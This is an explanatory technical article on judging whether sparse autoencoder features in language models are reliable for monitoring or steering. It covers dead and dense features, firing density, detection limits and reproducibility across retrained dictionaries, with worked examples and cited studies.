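# How to decide whether an internal feature of a language model can be trusted for monitoring or steering

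## What a learned feature is and what trusting it means

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes down the computations the network learns, and interpretability researchers try to work them out. Since 2023 much of the field has relied on sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands or millions of components called features. Researchers attach a description to a feature, such as "mentions of food", and then either watch it to learn what the model is processing (monitoring) or change it to alter what the model writes (steering). Both uses depend on assumptions about that feature, and those assumptions can fail separately.

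### Activity, neurons and directions

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), writes the result as the sum of the starting vector and all the updates so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is the model's internal activity at that point. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which gives its prediction. Later layers all work from the same running sum, so a researcher who adds a vector partway through the stack changes the input to every layer after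 that point.

The obvious place to look for meaning is the single neuron, a unit inside a layer that outputs one number. Some neurons track one recognisable thing. Others seemed not to, and researchers call these polysemantic. The most famous, as Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation for why single neurons respond to unrelated concepts was superposition. If a model needs more concepts than it has dimensions, it cannot give each concept its own neuron. It can still give each one a direction in activation space, nearly at right angles to the others, and each neuron then responds to many concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that neurons respond to unrelated concepts from superposition, which is one possible explanation.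 For example, two concepts stored along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) fit into two dimensions without superposition, yet both neurons respond to both concepts. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis.

In 2026, researchers challenged the case against neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same error budget to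 23 open models. It found that within a model family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 286,000 in the largest. The dispute is unresolved, but it probably weakens the argument that interpretability needs a learned dictionary. Neurons still need testing because a neuron, like a learned feature, has a rule for when it fires and a vector that it adds, and people can be wrong about either.

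### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity

If concepts are directions, one can try to learn the directions from data. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the standard form in two equations:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activity at one token, a vector of n numbers. W_enc is the encoder matrix, with one row for each of M features, and b_enc is a list of offsets, one per feature. M is much larger than n (M is 131,000 in the dictionaries they trained). The function σ sets most of the results to zero, and its output, f(x), is the list of feature activations, none of them negative. W_dec is the decoder matrix, whose i-th column, d_i, is the decoder direction of feature i, and b_dec is a constant offset. The reconstruction x̂ is b_dec plus a few decoder directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

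Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared distance between the activity and its reconstruction. S is a penalty that grows as more features fire, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Some versions add another term, for instance to revive dead latents, which are features that rarely or never fire.

The versions differ mainly in how they keep most activations at zero:

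- ReLU versions zero out negative values and add an L1 penalty, the sum of all activations, which pushes the small positive ones towards zero.
- TopK versions keep the k largest values at each token, discard the rest, and need no penalty.
- JumpReLU versions learn a threshold for each feature, zero out anything below it, leave anything above it unchanged, and penalise the number of active features (the L0 penalty).

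The choice of sparsity method affects what an activation means. Suppose the model's activity is just two numbers, x = (3, 1), and there is a single feature with decoder direction (1, 0) and no offsets. If the feature's activation is f, the reconstruction is (f, 0) and the squared error is (3 − f)² + 1. Under an L1 penalty with weight λ, the loss is lowest at f = 3 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the activation is 2.5 where the true amount is 3. This is the shrinkage that Rajamanoharan and colleagues set out to avoid. A penalty on the number of active features is the same for any positive f, so the best positive value is still 3. L1 training can also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder direction. Developers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1. TopK avoids shrinkage too, but a feature can drop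 to zero at a token merely because k others were larger, which matters when setting an alarm on a TopK feature.

The loss does not involve concepts, labels or what the model does next, so features are described after training. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) divides the description methods into input-based ones, which summarise the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, and output-based ones, which list the tokens whose scores its decoder direction raises. The two kinds of description can disagree, but they match fairly well for one feature in the survey, which fires on a passage about cooking starch and promotes "food", "Foods" and "consumer".

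Papers use the word "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure in the model's activity that both predicts a concept and helps cause the model to express it. Papers that train dictionaries usually call every unit of the dictionary a feature, so whether a unit meets either condition still has to be tested.

### Reading and writing

Reading a feature means computing its activation and watching it. In the two-number example the activation is 3, and a monitor might raise an alarm whenever it passes 2. Writing to a feature means changing the activity along its decoder direction, by either ablation or steering. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, here 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), and leaves (0, 1). Steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction, so a coefficient of 2 gives (3, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 1). Ablation has an effect only where the feature fires, because elsewhere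 there is nothing to subtract, while steering changes the activity on any text, even text where the feature would never have fired.

Papers differ in how they carry out these operations, which matters when comparing their results. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, subtract the feature's contribution from the real activity and leave everything else in place. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, edit the feature's activation and then replace the original activity with the decoder's output, which also discards whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. In the example, ablating the feature this way would give (0, 0), although the lost 1 did not come from the feature. They also multiply their coefficient by the largest activation on the prompt, so if that activation were 3, a coefficient of 2 would add 6.

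Reading a feature uses its encoder direction and writing to it uses its decoder direction, and the two need not match. Suppose the encoder direction were (0, 3). On the activity (3, 1), the feature's value would still be 0 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 3, so ablation and steering would give the same results as before. But the value would now depend only on the second number, while ablating or steering the feature would change only the first.

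The usual measure of how well two directions match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom line divides by their lengths, so only direction counts. The value is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The encoder (0, 3) and decoder (1, 0) have a cosine of 0, while the cosine of (3, 1) and (1, 0) is 3/√10, about 0.95. In 2,500 dimensions, unlike in the plane, two directions drawn at random typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so a cosine of 0.5 between two features is far larger than chance would typically produce. Liu and Deng report that encoder and decoder directions align closely in the dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, so real features seldom have a mismatch as large as the invented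 one's.

Even so, what activates a feature may not match its effect on the output. Arad and colleagues show a feature that fires strongly on "primary" and whose decoder direction also points to "primary". Steering with it at a medium coefficient makes the text mention a teacher, and at a high one makes the model repeat "school" rather than "primary", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature points to "hair" but does not fire most strongly on hair words. Steering with it at a well-chosen coefficient produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. The feature would fail as a detector of the word "hair", though it may well track something else, such as places where the word is about to come.

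Neurons show the same split. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that adds the token "John" in two unrelated settings: a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and a prompt asking who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is coherent even though its inputs look unrelated, and the automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. They found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

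### The claims inside "this feature is trustworthy"

A person who calls a feature trustworthy may be making any of six claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | For monitoring | For steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fires | The feature is active on some share of ordinary text | Required | Required for ablation only |
| It is reproducible | Retraining the dictionary gives nearly the same direction | Supporting evidence | Supporting evidence |
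| Its label is right | The description fits where the feature fires | Required | Not enough: the label must describe the effect |
| It detects the concept | It fires when the concept is present and not otherwise | Required | Not required |
| Changing it has the stated effect | Ablation or steering moves the output as predicted | Not required | Required |
| The change disturbs little else | Other behaviour stays as it was | Not required | Required |

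Reproducibility is only supporting evidence because a fixed dictionary keeps working whether or not another training run would have found the same feature. Failure to reproduce a feature undermines the claim that it is a property of the model rather than of one training run.

None of these claims follows from the one above it. A feature can fire regularly and still exist only because of the seed, the random starting point of training. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the features stay the same across seeds. Finding the same direction across seeds doesn't show that its description in words is correct. A convincing description is also weaker evidence than it looks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks,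 which have not learned anything.

A feature can be a poor detector even when its label correctly describes its strongest activations. The person who wrote the label never saw the cases where the concept occurred but the feature stayed at zero. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that fails to fire on "short", because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. A monitor built on the general feature would miss that word every time.

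A feature that detects a concept well may still have little effect on the model's behaviour when it is changed. The model may carry the information at that layer without using it there, or other features may carry the same concept, so that ablating one changes little. Changing a feature can also affect behaviours other than the target. Barez and colleagues measure specificity as the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. An effect of 0.6 on the target and 0.2 on each of two controls gives a specificity of 0.6. This score depends heavily on the choice of controls because it leaves out side effects that nobody measured.

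Even when one of these claims is false for a feature, the others can still be true. The "hair" feature doesn't work as a detector of hair words, but it steers well. So judging a feature for monitoring requires evidence about firing and detection, and judging it for steering requires evidence about effects and side effects.

Whether success on one test makes success on another more likely is an empirical matter, and researchers usually answer it with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank a set of features by each of two measures and compare the ranks. With n features, no ties, and D the difference between a feature's two ranks,

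ρ = 1 − 6 ΣD² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose four features have explanation scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and steering effects of 5, 40, 1 and 2. Their ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 on the first measure and 2, 1, 4, 3 on the second. Each feature's two ranks differ by 1, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. If the effect of 40 were 400, ρ would be the same, which is useful when two measures have different scales and a few extreme values. However, ρ doesn't show whether any of the effects is large enough to matter. It also describes the whole set of features rather than individual ones. Here ρ is fairly high, but the feature with the best explanation score has an eighth of the steering effect of the feature with the second-best score.

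## Finding dead features and judging how often a feature fires

The easiest test of a feature is to run the model over a large sample of text and count the tokens on which the feature fires. This needs no labels, and one pass over the sample covers every feature in the dictionary. A feature's activation density is its count divided by the total number of tokens. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) counts any nonzero activation as firing. A dead feature has a density of zero or negligibly above zero.

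Researchers disagree about how rarely a feature must fire to count as dead. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, called a feature dead if it stayed at zero over ten million tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, used the same rule. Barez and colleagues suggest a density below 0.01%, adjusted to the case. This is far stricter, because a feature at that density still fires about 1,000 times in ten million tokens. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) calls a feature alive if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions exceeds 0.1, however often it fires. A feature with encoder (0, 3) and decoder (1, 0) would fail this test even if it fired constantly. A reported share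 of dead features therefore means little unless the report also gives the rule and the number of tokens used.

### Why features die and how developers revive them

Training adjusts a feature's encoder using only the tokens on which the feature fires. On any other token, the feature's activation is zero and stays zero under a small change to the encoder, so there is no gradient to indicate which way to adjust it. Once a feature stops firing on all tokens, training can no longer revive it by adjusting its encoder.

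Enforcing sparsity makes features more likely to die. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Templeton, Batson and Henighan suggest that under an L1 penalty some features never learn a useful decoder direction. Whenever such a feature fires, training pushes its activation down, until it hardly fires. In a TopK dictionary, a feature can also die if k other features have higher activations on every token.

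Some features are dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to the average activity μ. If w is a feature's encoder direction, its value before any zeroing is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

and the first term is the same on every token. Suppose one number in the activity is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on that number starts at +10 and fires on everything. One with a weight of −0.01 starts at −10 and never fires. They measure the problem with γ, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a sample of 100,000 tokens, they derive the share of features that ReLU leaves dead at the start as Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about one feature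 in 100,000 at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the measured share. Subtracting the mean before training removes the cause. On AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, it cut the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Language models are easier, and on every one they tried they could train a dictionary with no dead features.

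The older remedy for dead features is resampling. At four points in training, Bricken and colleagues looked for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, about 100 million tokens. For each one, they sampled an input, favouring those the dictionary reconstructed badly, and set the feature's decoder direction to match it. They gave the encoder vector the same direction but a small norm, so that the revived feature would fire only weakly at first. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses a version of this, but switches it off when more than 80% of features are dead.

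Gao and colleagues instead trained dead features to predict the reconstruction error e = x − x̂. The dead features with the largest values (typically 512 of them) produce an estimate ê of that error, and the auxiliary loss ‖e − ê‖² is added to the main loss, typically with a weight of 1/32. This gives dead features a gradient and requires about 10% more computation. Gao and colleagues also started every encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. Without these remedies, up to 90% of their features died. With both, only 7% died in a dictionary of 16 million. Templeton and colleagues had reported 2% dead at one million features, 35% at four million and 65% at 34 million.

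The auxiliary loss is now common, and recent dictionaries trained with it have few dead features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) applied it at the same weight and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all the dictionaries it released. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), at least 99% of features stayed alive with the loss, while standard dictionaries trained without it on 50 million tokens had 61% to 83% dead on Qwen3-8B, depending on the layer, and 54% to 69% on Gemma 2 2B. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, 29.4% of the features in one dictionary were dead when 64 could fire at once and 4.1% when 256 could, which is consistent with competition killing features. Adding the auxiliary loss to the 64-feature setting reduced the dead share to 0.4%.

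A low dead rate in a dictionary is weak evidence about any one feature in it. Templeton and colleagues found their best-known feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, in the dictionary that was 65% dead. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the weights that left 1,699 of 16,384 features alive, and the success rate of steering rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. That comparison covers only features with a valid written explanation, and 115 of the 300 live features they sampled had none. Counting all 115 as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%, so the gain may be much smaller. Still, steering with the explained features worked no worse after the penalty left about nine in ten features dead.

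### Reading a density histogram

A density histogram shows how many features have each density, with density on a logarithmic scale because the values range over many powers of ten. Zero has no logarithm, so features that never fired in the sample don't appear on the plot and need a separate count.

In one of the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, the histogram of feature densities has two humps, one around 10⁻⁵ and one around 10⁻⁷. Almost all the features in the higher-density hump were interpretable. Almost none in the lower-density hump were, and Bricken and colleagues named it the ultralow density cluster and judged it to be an artefact of training. A cut-off of 0.01% would discard most of the interpretable features along with this cluster. The ten-million-token rule would keep too much of the cluster. A feature with a density of 10⁻⁷ fires once in ten million tokens on average and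 has a 37% chance of not firing at all, so the rule would call only about a third of such features dead. It is better to look for the gap between the humps. Where the humps overlap, Bricken and colleagues separated the clusters by also plotting each feature's encoder offset and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions.

Features in this cluster are bad candidates for monitoring or steering. Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* reproduced the cluster and found that its members were all in effect the same feature, with nearly identical encoder directions. Anthropic summarises their decoder directions as indistinguishable from random. Monitoring a hundred of these features would therefore give about one signal, and steering with one would amount to adding a random vector. Features that almost never fire also occur without L1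 training. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests dictionaries on artificial data, found that when few features could fire at once, many that were counted as dead still fired, but far too rarely to show up in the test window.

### What zero firings prove

If a feature fires independently on each token with probability p, the chance of seeing no firings in N tokens is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pN = ln 20, or about 3. So if a feature never fires in N tokens, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/N. For ten million tokens, the bound is about 3 in ten million.

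A deployed model may process a billion tokens a day, so a feature at the upper bound of 3 firings per ten million tokens would fire 300 times a day. The 95% confidence level also applies to only one feature at a time. If all 16,384 features of a dictionary had a true rate equal to the bound, about 820 of them would not fire in the sample.

The independence assumption is usually false, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and share its subject. Bricken and colleagues show a feature for Arabic script firing on every token of a short passage. Ten million tokens might come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If a feature fires only in one kind of document, the sample contains only 10,000 independent chances to see it. If it never fires, the upper bound on the share of such documents is 3 in 10,000. If the feature fires on a tenth of the tokens in those documents, its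 density could be as high as 3 in 100,000, a hundred times the bound that assumes independent tokens. Sampling a few tokens from each of many documents gives a tighter bound than sampling whole documents.

Even a tight bound holds only for the kind of text in the sample. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens in that study. The same feature could look dead on a sample of English web pages, but it would fire often in a chatbot for Arabic speakers. The dictionary's training text also matters. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that dictionaries trained on broad text use their limited features for frequent, generic patterns, so a specialist concept may have no feature. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) continued training their dictionaries for Google's chat models on real user prompts and the models' replies. That kind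 of text is also the right sample for measuring feature density in a chatbot.

A feature that doesn't fire on web text may be working correctly. For example, a feature for instructions on making a nerve agent should fire on almost no web text. To distinguish it from a dead latent, one has to run the model on text that contains the concept.

### Features that fire on a large share of tokens

Dense features are at the high-frequency end of the histogram. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines them as features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more dense features in TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, and found that these features tended to be harder to interpret. Many developers have treated them as a defect. The interpretability company Goodfire kept to L1 training for its Llama 3 dictionaries partly to avoid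 them. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on high-frequency features, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the penalty stopped them from forming.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that averaging interpretability over randomly chosen features hides dense features, which is a good reason to worry about them. For example, in a dictionary of 16,000 features with 50 active at each token, 20 features that each fire on half of all tokens make up about 0.1% of the dictionary but a fifth of its activity.

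Removing features that fire very often may make the dictionary less faithful to the model. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposed a penalty on these features, and a comment on the post objected that they might span directions the model uses all the time. If so, splitting them into features that fire less often could raise interpretability scores while describing the model less well.

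Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a dictionary, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the model's activity, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equally large set of non-dense features, dense features appeared again. Longer training didn't reduce their number. This is strong evidence that something in the model's activity is dense, though it doesn't show that each dense feature matches one thing. An earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that the subspace stays the same across seeds but the individual features change.

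Most of the densest features come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. This is probably because activations cannot be negative, so a quantity that can be either positive or negative needs two features to represent it. Monitoring only one of the pair misses half of the quantity's range.

Sun and colleagues sorted dense features into six kinds with automated tests:

| Kind | What it tracks | Test |
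|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 in either direction |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the predicted way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder's length lies in the ten weakest output directions |
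| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 tokens it raises or lowers most share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
| PCA | The direction in which activity varies most | Cosine above 0.75 with that direction |

Context-binding features are the most awkward for monitoring because what they track changes between texts, so no fixed label fits them. In one text, a feature in layer 12 seemed to track facts about a casino while its opposite tracked the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two tracked healthcare and a press conference. Such features can still be used for steering within one document, since steering along them moved the model's writing towards whichever topic the feature had followed in that text. A language model judged the match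 between the steered writing and the feature's examples unclear in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts.

These results are evidence against discarding a feature merely because it is dense, but they don't show that dense features in general can be trusted. The six kinds cover less than half of the dense features, nearly all the classification comes from one model, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense features are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

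### How density limits a detector

Density limits how well a feature can detect a concept. If the concept is present on a share q of tokens and the feature fires on a share p of the same tokens, the overlap can't exceed the smaller share. So at most q/p of the firings can be correct, and the feature can catch at most p/q of the concept's tokens.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens (q). If a feature fires on 10% of tokens, at most 1.3% of its firings can be on Arabic. A feature with a density of 10⁻⁵ can fire on at most 0.8% of Arabic tokens. These limits rule out many candidates before anyone reads an example. If the monitor has an alarm threshold, p becomes the share of tokens with activations above it. When the Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues was barely active, 25% of the tokens were Arabic, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. If the monitor flags whole documents,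 p and q must be shares of documents, and a feature that fires once in each relevant document may be enough.

No such limit applies to steering, which adds the decoder direction whether or not the feature fires. Firing frequency also only weakly predicts steering's side effects. Features that fail to return after retraining tend to fire less often, but a healthy firing frequency doesn't prove that a feature is stable or a good detector. For example, a feature that fires on exactly 0.13% of tokens satisfies both limits for Arabic script but could still miss every Arabic token.

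## Checking whether the feature returns when the dictionary is retrained

Researchers test whether a feature exists only because of the random seed by retraining the dictionary from other seeds, on the same model and text, and looking for the feature in each new dictionary. This takes far more compute than counting firings, since every extra observation requires a whole training run. Researchers also need a rule for deciding when features in two dictionaries are the same, because the order of features is arbitrary and feature 12 in one run has no connection with feature 12 in the next.

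### Matching features between dictionaries

Researchers usually compute the cosine between the feature's decoder direction and every decoder direction in the retrained dictionary, and count the feature as found if the highest cosine is at least 0.7. This nearest-neighbour matching allows two features in the original dictionary to match the same feature in the retrained one.

One-to-one matching rules that out by giving each feature exactly one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of the two dictionaries with the highest total cosine. Suppose the first dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Pairing (1, 0) with its copy and (0, 1) with (0.6, 0.8) gives cosines of 1 and 0.8, which total 1.8. The other pairing gives 0.6 and 0, which total 0.6, so the algorithm picks the first.

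The choice between the two rules hardly matters. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that 97.8% of the features matched under either rule were matched under both. Whether the rule also covers the encoder matters more. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, call a feature shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook report this strict count alongside the looser one based on decoders alone. The strict count is the better guide for monitoring because a monitor uses the encoder.

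A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activity, the one nearest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.14 with it. But 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two features the same, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees between them. Two features can each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third and be at right angles to each other.

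Features from two dictionaries look more alike by chance when the activations have fewer dimensions or the dictionaries have more features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore compares every stability score with the score for random dictionaries. In runs with little compute, the reconstruction error could appear to have converged while decoder directions from different seeds were hardly more alike than chance. So a low reconstruction error doesn't show that retraining would produce the same features.

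With more than one retraining, the matches give a rate. Researchers train N + 1 dictionaries, pick one as the anchor, and count how many of the other N contain a match for a given anchor feature. If X of them do, the estimated reappearance rate is

p̂ = X / N

### The share of features that return

Early evidence was reassuring. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 learned similar features when trained with two different random seeds. Dictionaries trained only to preserve the model's final output did not, which suggests that many different sets of features can produce the same output.

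Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement in TopK dictionaries. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. The matched pairs fell into two groups, close counterparts and nearly unrelated features, and only 42% of the features were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Even with nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it.

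Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often individual features return. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, so each anchor feature had 95 chances to return. The mean rate was about 75%. Paulo and Belrose found a lower rate, 42%, but they used a stricter matching rule, larger dictionaries and a different model. Many features returned in nearly every run, a smaller group returned in almost none, and relatively few were in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

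The proportions depend on how the dictionary enforces sparsity. These are results for the same layer and dictionary size:

| Dictionary | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the dictionary reproduces. ReLU dictionaries were the most stable and the least accurate. Training the TopK dictionaries for longer reduced their unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

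The share of unstable features depends even more on the model and layer. With TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features, 21.9% of features were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 but only 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. In a dictionary of 65,536 features for layer 7 of Pythia-160M, 46.8% of features were unstable. Published figures therefore can't replace a measurement on the dictionary one plans to use.

### The case for making consistency a standard measure

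Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency across runs as a priority, and propose a single number for it, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. For two dictionaries of M features with decoder directions a_i and b_j, it is

PW-MCC = (1/M) max Σ |cos(a_i, b_j)|

where the sum runs over the pairs in a one-to-one matching and the maximum is over all such matchings. In the two-feature example above, the best matching has cosines of 1 and 0.8, so the coefficient is 0.9.

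The coefficient is an average over the whole dictionary, so it gives little information about any one feature. A value of 0.8 could mean that every feature has a partner with a cosine of 0.8, or that 80% have perfect partners and the rest have partners at right angles. Taking the absolute value of the cosine also counts opposite directions as a perfect match, which is wrong for steering because adding one has the opposite effect to adding the other.

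Matched features in TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.80. Pairs with higher cosines also tended to have more similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched features' written explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and pairs with cosines below 0.11 averaged 1.71. Features that fired often were more consistent. The mean cosine was 0.51 for the rarest features, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequent.

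In these experiments, TopK was more consistent than ReLU, whereas Paulo and Belrose, and also Gerasimov and colleagues, found the reverse. Differences in set-up probably explain this. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each type of dictionary its highest coefficient, while the other two studies compared dictionaries at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionary also had many features that almost never fired, which lowered its average. The ranking therefore probably depends on the training settings as well as the type of dictionary, so the type alone isn't enough reason to assume a feature is reproducible.

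The case for priority rests on four claims:

- Other researchers cannot replicate an explanation or a circuit built from features that their own dictionary lacks.
- If features return, researchers can carry labels over to a retrained dictionary instead of writing them again.
- When the training text is private, outsiders cannot check a feature against it, so its return across runs is one of the few signs that it isn't an accident.
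- Steering, ablation and the removal of knowledge from a model already assume that the target is a well-defined thing.

The first two are strong. The fourth is weaker for a dictionary that nobody plans to retrain, because one can measure the effect of its features directly.

Paulo and Belrose, by contrast, conclude from instability that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the model's activity, but that researchers should not read it as a list of the features the model truly uses. Song and colleagues answer that a useful decomposition is worth more when its parts are stable, and that a stability of 0.80 is attainable. They also reject the objection that researchers should concentrate on circuits instead, on the grounds that circuits consist of features. By 2026 their request had become more modest. The published version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency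 in Sparse Autoencoders*, asks researchers to report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose every activity vector is exactly a weighted sum of k decoder directions, and no two different sets of weights with k nonzero entries give the same vector. Then enough examples determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features. The theorem they adapt guarantees this with k × C(M, k)² suitable examples, where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the dictionary's M features. For k = 64 and M = 16,384 that is more than 10³⁶⁰, and real dictionaries don't reconstruct exactly. The theorem shows that agreement is possible in principle, but it doesn't predict how much to expect from a real training run.

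### How many retrainings are enough

Suppose a feature returns in all of five retrainings. If the runs are independent and the feature returns in each with probability p, the chance of this result is p⁵, which is 5% when p is about 0.55. So we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is above about 0.55. By the same calculation, if a feature never returns in five runs, p could still be as high as about 0.45.

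Showing that a feature returns more than 95% of the time takes far more runs. If the feature returns in every run, 59 runs are enough, because 59 is the smallest N for which 0.95^N ≤ 0.05. If it misses once, 93 are needed. Gerasimov and colleagues made 95 comparisons and could label a feature stable after as many as four misses, but 91 returns out of 95 show only that the true rate is above about 0.91.

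These bounds ignore useful knowledge about dictionaries in general. In a dictionary like the GPT-2 one, half the features might have a return rate of 0.97, 40% a rate of 0.7, and the remaining 10% might almost never return. A feature from the first group would have an 86% chance of returning five times out of five, and one from the second group would have a 17% chance. About 86% of the features that return all five times would therefore belong to the first group. This reasoning only works if researchers pick the feature without regard to how it behaves and roughly know the proportions of each group in the dictionary.

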